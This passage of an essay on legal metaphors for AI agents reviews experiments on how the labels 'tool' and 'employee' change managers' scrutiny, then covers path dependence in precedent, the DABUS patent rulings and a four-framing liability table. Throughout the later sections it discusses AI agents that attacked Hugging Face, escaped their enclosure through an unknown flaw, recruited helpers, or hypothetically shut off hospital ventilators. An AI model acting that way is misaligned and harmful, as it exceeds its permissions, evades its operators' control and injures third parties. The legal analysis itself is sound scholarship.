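| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7.1 points | 42% | +1.5 points |
| Asked for another review | 50% | +22.1 points | 45% | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51% | −9.3 points | 62% | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility assigned to AI | 19% | +8.4 points | 12% | +1.7 points |

In companies with AI on the organization chart, the review score fell by 16% and requests for another review rose by 44%. The "human employee" label caused no comparable fall in the score, so managers' trust in a subordinate does not alone explain the drop.

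These managers' reviews were worse under the "AI employee" label than under the "AI tool" label, but some of their extra requests for help were sensible. More of those who needed help asked for it, and decisions about whether to ask matched the managers' actual performance about 17 percentage points more often.

Even when the researchers attributed the drafts to a tool, the average manager caught only 41% of the errors, so the label was not the main weakness in these reviews. An oversight rule that relies on one person checking an AI agent's work in limited time would have a problem whatever the company called the agent.

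The managers also said how much decision-making authority they would delegate to an assistant like this one. The "AI employee" label did not significantly change their answers, even in companies with AI on the org chart. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that thinking of an AI agent as a clerk leads a manager to set its payment limit too high, though that might still happen.

### How reliable is the result?

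The organisation-chart result is based on a small sample. Of the 857 participants, 44 failed an attention check, and the researchers could score reviews from only 713 of the remaining 813. If 23% of those 713 came from companies with AI on the chart, the key comparison involved about 55 people under each label.

The sample is small, so the estimates are imprecise. The label lowered the review score by 0.084 more in companies with AI on the chart than in other companies, but the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.16. The evidence on requests for another review is stronger. The two kinds of company also differed in how managers assigned responsibility, but these differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The researchers tested many outcomes and report no statistical correction for doing so, which makes it more likely that one of the results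 is a fluke.

The finding would be more convincing if the researchers had committed themselves to this comparison before seeing the data. They registered the experiment on 6 January 2026, three days before it began. The public entry, Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers planned the comparison. (Their draft dates the experiment to January 2025, but the ethics approval is from December 2025, so the year is almost certainly a slip.)

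Still, there are some reasons to trust the comparison. Managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced their answers. The final sample was close to the 790 the researchers had expected. They also offer the plausible explanation that calling software an employee affects people only if their company already treats it as one.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, but not whether a manager's company had AI on its organisation chart. Companies with AI on the chart were larger, and their managers were more junior on average. The label's effect did not follow the same pattern when the researchers divided managers by company size, industry or daily use of AI, but they report no similar check for seniority. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding an AI agent to the chart makes managers less careful.

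The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had produced the drafts. A manager might check a new tool more carefully than an established one, whatever it is called. But the human Alex had been there for six months too, and his drafts were not reviewed any worse.

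Accounts written for managers often left out these limits. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice about a Harvard Business Review article, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors". It cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup. The 18% probably comes from companies with AI on the chart, because the notice also reports shifts in responsibility of nine and eight percentage points, which match the results for those companies.

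The notice doesn't explain why the figure is 18% rather than 16%. The most likely reason is that they measure different things. The 16% is the fall in the combined review score, while the share of errors caught fell by about 19%, based on the draft's rounded figures. The article may have used a later version of that calculation.

*AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026) repeated the 18% figure as though it applied to managers in general. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* more accurately reported that the label barely mattered to most managers.

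In their short summary, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list damage to "professional identity and trust" among the findings of a randomised experiment. This goes further than their draft, where the evidence on trust comes from the earlier survey. Managers in that survey whose leaders described AI as a teammate tended to report less trust in how the company would use it, but something else about those companies could explain the correlation. In the experiment, the "AI employee" label did not significantly affect managers' worries about their jobs.

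### Credit and blame

The change in how managers assigned responsibility is the result most relevant to liability law. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a company that named its AI agent Kevin, where people react to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles told HCAMag that someone who calls a spreadsheet Steve may eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. Software can't pay compensation, so this habit could leave an injured customer with nobody who accepts responsibility.

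In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. MIT Sloan notes that all the money went to the art collective that selected, printed and marketed the picture, although machine learning researchers and others had contributed to it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) also found a framing effect in judgments about AI art. Describing the AI as a tool or as an agent changed how human-like people thought it was, and people who saw AI as more human-like divided responsibility differently from those who did not. The change in framing therefore had consequences for artists and AI practitioners.

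This is useful early evidence that a description can redirect credit among the people behind an AI system. But praising someone for a picture is very different from blaming someone for a computer intrusion. Similarly, the mistakes that managers reviewed in ALEX-3's drafts had harmed nobody. A court has to decide who owed the injured person a duty, and its answer may differ from most people's sense of who was at fault.

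### What the experiments can't show about judges

The participants in these experiments were students, paid online volunteers and managers, none of whom were deciding lawsuits or voting on bills. But wording can affect judges too. In 2001, the legal scholars Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported an experiment in which American federal magistrate judges considered whether the parties to a lawsuit should settle. About 40% favoured settlement when they saw the choice from the plaintiff's side, as a possible gain, compared with 25% when they saw it from the defendant's side, as a possible loss. The experiment tested gains and losses, so it doesn't show how judges would respond to metaphors for AI.

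Most participants in the metaphor experiments also read only one description, whereas a judge usually hears two, as in Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent. Competing metaphors might cancel each other out, or the first one the judge hears might prevail. The crime experiments can't show which happens, because no participant heard an opponent's reply.

Judges also have to give reasons that a higher court can review, which might lead them to examine a metaphor more carefully, as Judge Whyte did with the robot army in the eBay case. But a metaphor could still influence a judgment that never mentions it, just as most of the students who read about crime credited the statistics rather than the metaphor for their answers.

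The small average effects in these experiments don't prove that metaphors have little effect on law, although party loyalty and lobbying may influence legislators far more than a bill's vocabulary does. A judge who classifies an AI agent as a product may make its developer strictly liable, so in a close case, a slight influence on that classification could decide who pays. The experiments also measured people's answers within minutes, so they can't show whether a first impression would last through years of later cases.

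A more direct test would give judges the same account of the Hugging Face attack, calling OpenAI's agents software in one version and digital workers in another. Each judge would decide whether OpenAI should pay if nobody could prove its staff were careless. To test whether argument in court weakens the effect of the wording, half would also read an opposing lawyer's description before answering.

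## Do early metaphors lock in later law?

A metaphor that slightly influences one judge's ruling would matter much more if later courts and legislatures found the ruling hard to undo. Path dependence occurs when an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, so the outcome depends on the order of events. If liability law works this way, the first courts to call an AI agent a product or an employee could be choosing a rule that later judges will apply to very different software.

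### Influence, lock-in and good rules

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) distinguishes a broad meaning of path dependence from a narrow one. The broad meaning is that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. The narrow meaning, which Pierson adopts, is that each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns.

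Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that contains one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from one in two to two in three. After three reds, it is four in five. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw changes the proportions by less than one percentage point. The proportions settle at a level nobody could have predicted, and a second urn would probably settle at a different one.

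Courts that follow precedent behave somewhat like the urn. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), calls adherence to earlier decisions "an explicitly path-dependent process", because each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form. The order in which courts consider competing options can also affect which one survives. But a higher court can overrule a whole line of cases in one decision, and Pierson's example has no equivalent way to empty the urn.

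A legal rule is path-dependent only if the cost of changing it helps to keep it in place. Suppose the first court to consider a delivery robot calls it a vehicle, and courts still do so twenty years later. The rule is path-dependent if it has lasted partly because changing it would be costly, for instance because insurers and manufacturers have organised their business around treating the robots as vehicles. But later judges may have followed the first judgment because they found it helpful, even though they could easily have departed from it, which is ordinary influence. Or the rule may work so well that any court starting afresh would choose it.

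A path-dependent rule need not be bad or permanent. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but a country that wants to switch has to rebuild junctions and retrain everyone at once. Sweden switched in 1967, after four years of preparation.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that an early metaphor fixes later law depends on four premises:

1. The framing changes legal judgments.
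2. Those judgments enter precedents, statutes or institutions.
3. Reversing them becomes costly.
4. A different early metaphor would have left different law.

The experiments provide the cleanest evidence that framing changes judgments, although the average effects were small and nobody was deciding a real lawsuit. In actual cases, the effect is harder to isolate. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a company that rented tiny antennas to subscribers to watch broadcast television over the internet. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) describes three comparisons made in the case. Aereo's lawyers likened the service to a home antenna with a video recorder, which is lawful. The majority compared it to cable television and ruled against it. The dissenters compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. Each comparison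 supported the conclusion of those who used it, so readers can't tell from the opinions whether the comparison or the conclusion came first.

The evidence that judgments enter the wider law is stronger. Courts follow precedents, and legislatures copy categories into statutes, as Congress did when it brought computer programs under copyright law. Precedent can also keep judges from seeing that a rule needs review. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that judges have less to justify when they see nothing new in a case, so they are arguably less likely to notice that conditions have changed. A judge who sees an AI agent as ordinary software may never explain why the old rule fits it.

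Many early judgments lead nowhere, however. The Air Canada chatbot decision bound no other court, and the Character.AI case settled before any appeal.

### Why reversal can be costly

Pierson, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, lists four conditions that make switching harder over time, and each has a plausible equivalent in AI law. If a legislature classes AI agents as products, regulators pay to set up testing bodies (large set-up costs), and lawyers become skilled at arguing about defects (learning). Insurers and neighbouring countries find it convenient to use the same category (coordination). Companies design their software for the category they expect to win, which helps it win (adaptive expectations).

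Crootof and Ard call legal lock-in "analogical entrenchment" and give two causes. People may value a stable rule more than a better one, and the legal category affects how the technology develops. Their example is a company that can remotely switch off a customer's household appliances. Courts could compare the company to a repossession agent, a public utility or a landlord, each with different duties towards the customer. The company would then design its next appliance around whichever duties it had.

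Their most striking example of entrenchment is the law on submarines. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 gave submarines the same duties as surface warships, including having to make sure that a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it. A submarine has no room for these people and cannot safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, yet it technically still binds the countries that accepted it.

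This example supports the premise less than it seems to. The treaty text was hard to change, but it did not control what navies did. The comparison also may not have been a mistake. By 1930, every naval power knew what submarines could do, and Britain, which depended on merchant shipping, had wanted to abolish them. A rule that made submarines nearly useless against merchant ships suited that aim.

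The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that avoidable mistakes last long in markets, because an investor can profit by backing the better option. If nobody could have known at the time that another option was better, they see no inefficiency to explain. Pierson replies that social scientists still want to know why events went one way and not another, and that politics lacks the market's ways of correcting mistakes. Nobody can profit from a better liability rule by patenting it or buying shares in it. Politicians also plan over shorter periods than investors do, and political institutions usually make change difficult.

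People have more reason to litigate over a bad rule than over a good one, which gives judges repeated chances to replace it. How often they do so depends partly on how strictly they follow precedent. Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, contrasts weak precedent with strict adherence and argues that institutional changes have made the common law less efficient. Hathaway would have courts follow precedent less strictly where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful.

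A rule is also harder to reverse when more of the law relies on it. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, calls this reliance embeddedness and stresses that the law sometimes breaks with its past. By that measure, Congress could easily amend a definition of "AI agent" that appears in one statute, but changing the meaning of "employee" would be much harder because tax, pension and workplace safety law all depend on it.

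### Cardozo's warning

The most famous judicial warning about metaphors concerns habit more than cost. It comes from a lawsuit by a passenger who was hurt getting off a New York streetcar in October 1916. A small company held the franchise for the route, but the Third Avenue Railway owned nearly all of that company's shares and had its own name on the cars. The passenger sued the Third Avenue Railway, arguing that it really ran the line.

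Courts in such cases often described a subsidiary as an "alias" or a "dummy". In *Berkey v. Third Avenue Railway Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1926) wrote that "metaphors in law are to be narrowly watched", because they begin by freeing thought and often end by enslaving it. He accepted these labels as long as nobody forgot that "the essential term to be defined is the act of operation". The passenger lost because the subsidiary had its own bank account, kept its own fares and paid its own drivers, and state law forbade the parent to take over the route without official approval.

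A judge can follow Cardozo's advice immediately by putting the label aside and asking who operated the streetcar or, in a modern case, who ran the AI agents and could have stopped them. Path dependence is harder to escape because, even if every judge agreed that the metaphor was poor, people would still have contracts, policies and software that relied on it.

### Would another metaphor have led elsewhere?

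The last premise is the hardest to prove, because we can't observe how the law would have developed otherwise. The ruling that compared Prodigy to a newspaper prompted Congress to pass Section 230, so American internet law might look different if the judge had compared it to a bookshop instead. This is good evidence that the comparison influenced later law, but it shows path dependence only in the broad sense, because Congress reacted against the ruling instead of going further in the same direction.

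The telegraph is a counterexample to the idea that early metaphors lock in later law. In *Parks v. Alta California Telegraph Co.* (1859), which Crootof and Ard mention, California's supreme court treated a telegraph company as a common carrier, a business that must answer for goods it loses almost regardless of fault. The court saw no real difference between carrying a message along a wire and carrying a parcel along a road. Most other American courts rejected the comparison, and in the 1870s California's legislature excluded telegraph messages from its definition of a common carrier. California ended up with much the same rule as most other states despite starting with a different metaphor, although in the meantime people who lost money over a garbled telegram had a stronger claim there than elsewhere.

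### Rival explanations

Even when a metaphor and a rule appear together and last for decades, something else may explain both, such as interested parties choosing the metaphor. After losing in the Supreme Court, Aereo told a lower court that if it resembled a cable company, it should get the licence that lets cable companies retransmit broadcasts for a fixed fee. Its technology was the same, but a different comparison now helped it. *Beyond Instrumentalism* (2018) notes that Google and Facebook have claimed free-speech protection when sued, while avoiding classification as consumer reporting agencies even though employers and banks use them to assess people. If companies can switch metaphors this easily, their lawyers and money may explain the rules better than the metaphors do. But interest alone does not decide the outcome, since Aereo lost with both comparisons.

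Existing doctrine also limits the choice of metaphor. In *United States v. One Automobile* (1916), a federal court in Montana considered a statute that let the government seize wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas. A car served the same purpose as a wagon, but the court held that the statute did not cover it. The *Aereo* majority was similarly constrained. The Supreme Court had compared cable television to a viewer's own antenna in 1968 and 1974, and Congress had rejected the result in 1976 by amending the Copyright Act. In 2014, Aereo asked the Court to accept a very similar comparison. However, today's doctrine may itself come from an older metaphor, so this explanation partly moves the problem back in time.

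One metaphor can also support opposite rules. In 1996, the activist John Perry Barlow described cyberspace as a separate place to argue that governments had no authority there. Lawyers later used the same metaphor to give website owners property rights that government courts would enforce. The Institute for Law & AI's review quotes Crootof's similar observation that "cyberspace" can suggest either a new frontier or one more territory under state control. Someone who knew that a court had adopted the place metaphor in 1996 could not have predicted from that alone which rule it would adopt next.

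The law can also use several metaphors for the same thing at once. Crootof and Ard suggest that a self-driving truck might be a "vehicle" under speed-limit laws and a "servant" when a court decides whether the company pays for a crash. A poor metaphor in one area of law would then not have to spread to others.

### An AI inventor in Australia

In an Australian patent case, a judge adopted a metaphor for AI and was reversed on appeal. In September 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for a patent on a food container and on devices for attracting attention. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. Australia's patent regulations require an applicant to name the inventor, and the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided in February 2021 that a machine did not qualify. Under section 15 of the Patents Act, a patent can go only to the inventor or to someone whose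 right comes from the inventor, and a machine cannot own a patent or transfer one.

Thaler had offered his own metaphor, arguing that he was entitled to DABUS's output because he owned DABUS, just as the owner of a fruit tree owns the fruit. The Deputy Commissioner answered that a tree's owner gets the fruit without any transfer from the tree, so the comparison did not help Thaler show that he had derived his right from the inventor.

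In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, decided on 30 July 2021, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system can be an inventor. He explained at length how neurons pass signals to each other and how artificial neural networks roughly model them. He also described earlier systems behind DABUS, in which one network produced ideas and another picked out the valuable ones, and reported the claim that the pair mimicked a circuit in the human brain.

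Beach gave three reasons. "Inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever does something. His reading reflected the reality that no human had devised some inventions. And nothing in the Act required the opposite conclusion. He did not think DABUS could own a patent, since only a human or another legal person can.

An article in The Conversation argues that the brain metaphor misled Beach by making the system seem autonomous. Its author had reviewed nearly 50 papers in Australian law journals that used the term "neural network". Two-thirds of their explanations of the term referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and only three papers engaged with the mathematics. The survey is good evidence that lawyers rely on the comparison, but weaker evidence that it affected Beach's reasoning. He called DABUS only "semi-autonomous" and said he was proceeding "without anthropomorphising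 its algorithms". None of his three reasons depends on comparing DABUS to a brain, though the comparison may have made it easier to believe that DABUS had done the inventing.

Five appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision on 13 April 2022. Their judgment, *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (Allsop, Nicholas and colleagues, 2022), recorded as an agreed fact that artificial neural networks "simulate the way in which the human brain processes and generates information", so they reached the opposite result with the same comparison before them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the judges treated the case as a "text-based" exercise in reading the statute. They also relied on the statute's history. Phillips Ormonde Fitzpatrick's *Full Federal Court says no to AI inventors* quotes their view that the right to a patent originates in "human endeavour", and Allens' *Australia clarifies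 its position on AI inventorship* (2022) explains that they went back to the Statute of Monopolies, an English law of the 1620s. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in November 2022.

Beach's ruling therefore lasted less than nine months, and the much older idea of an inventor as a human being prevailed. But the case is a weak test of lock-in, because the Commissioner appealed quickly and nobody had time to rely on the ruling. If it had stood for ten years, companies might have held thousands of patents naming AI systems as inventors, and a court would have hesitated to put them all in doubt.

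### The four framings side by side

An early choice between framings matters only if the framings lead to different results. The table applies each framing to the Hugging Face attack, assuming a court accepts the comparison as a starting point.

| Framing | Who pays for Hugging Face's loss | Standard of fault | OpenAI's main defence | Supervision owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | OpenAI if it was careless, otherwise Hugging Face | Negligence, because OpenAI had not sold the models | It took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the attack | Testing, a secure enclosure, few permissions and protected logs |
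| Employee | OpenAI | No carelessness by OpenAI needed, but the agents must have done wrong within the scope of their work | Software cannot commit a wrong, or the agents were on a frolic | Direction during the work, and checks on all copies after one misbehaves |
| Animal | OpenAI if it was careless, otherwise probably Hugging Face | Strict liability for a dangerous species or known tendency, but usually only for physical harm | Hugging Face lost data and suffered no physical harm | Confinement, with tighter control after each incident |
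| Legal agent | OpenAI if it was careless in choosing or supervising the agents, otherwise Hugging Face | Negligence, since the rules on authority mainly concern contracts | The agents had no authority to attack, and OpenAI supervised them properly | Clear limits, power to withdraw authority, and control over the recruitment of helpers |

If Hugging Face can prove that OpenAI was careless, OpenAI probably has to pay under all four framings, because a negligence claim against the company does not depend on what its AI agents resemble. A court that regards the missed warning signs as carelessness could decide the case without choosing a metaphor, although it might limit compensation for purely financial losses.

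Suppose OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Hugging Face would bear the loss if the agents were tools, or if they were legal agents but not employees. If they were employees, OpenAI would have to pay, provided the court accepted that software can commit a wrong and that the attack was part of the job.

The result under the animal framing depends on the harm. Hugging Face would probably recover nothing for its data. But if the agents had shut down a hospital's ventilators and injured patients, and the court compared the agents to tigers, OpenAI would have to pay even though it had been careful. So if a court adopted the tool framing in an early case about stolen data, and judges later extended that precedent without noticing that the harm was different, injured patients could be left without compensation.

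The framings differ less on supervision. A company that tested its AI agents, limited their access, monitored them and could stop them would meet most of the requirements in the last column, although an employer must also direct the work as it happens.

### Separating cause from justification

Researchers could test whether metaphors produce legal rules or only help to justify them by comparing places that began with different metaphors but had similar statutes, industries and legal traditions. American states are promising because they share the common law but make most of their own liability rules. Suppose one state's highest court first treats AI agents as employees and a similar state's court treats them as tools. If the rules still differ after both states have had the same experience of AI agents, and legislators who want to change them cite the cost of doing so, that would support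 lock-in. If the rules converge within a few years, as they did for the telegraph, that would count against it.

Thaler's patent applications came close to such a comparison, because he presented the same system, DABUS, to authorities in several countries. According to CommBar Matters' *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, by July 2021 he had succeeded only in South Africa and had failed in the United States, in Britain and at the European Patent Office. Davies Collison Cave, an intellectual property firm, describes the Australian court as the only one in the world to have accepted an AI inventor. Lawyers in every country could compare DABUS to a brain, but it was rejected as an inventor nearly everywhere, which suggests that the wording of patent law mattered more than the metaphor. But many of these patent laws have similar wording and history, so the agreement doesn't show what would have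 happened if the statutes had left the question open.

It would also help to check drafts, briefs and committee papers in a single case to see whether a metaphor appeared before anyone had settled on a result or only after lobbyists had asked for it. If interests drive the choice of metaphor, it should disappear when its sponsor no longer benefits from it, as Aereo's antenna did. If the metaphor itself influences decisions, courts should keep using it even when no party before them gains from it.

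Many American federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so luck partly determines who writes a district's first opinion on AI agents, much like the first draw from Pierson's urn. This gives researchers another way to test for lock-in. They could record how each judge had described software in earlier cases, then check whether districts whose first AI case went to a judge who favoured "tool" still had different law from other districts ten years later. They would need many districts, because one appeals court ruling could impose the same answer on all the districts below it.
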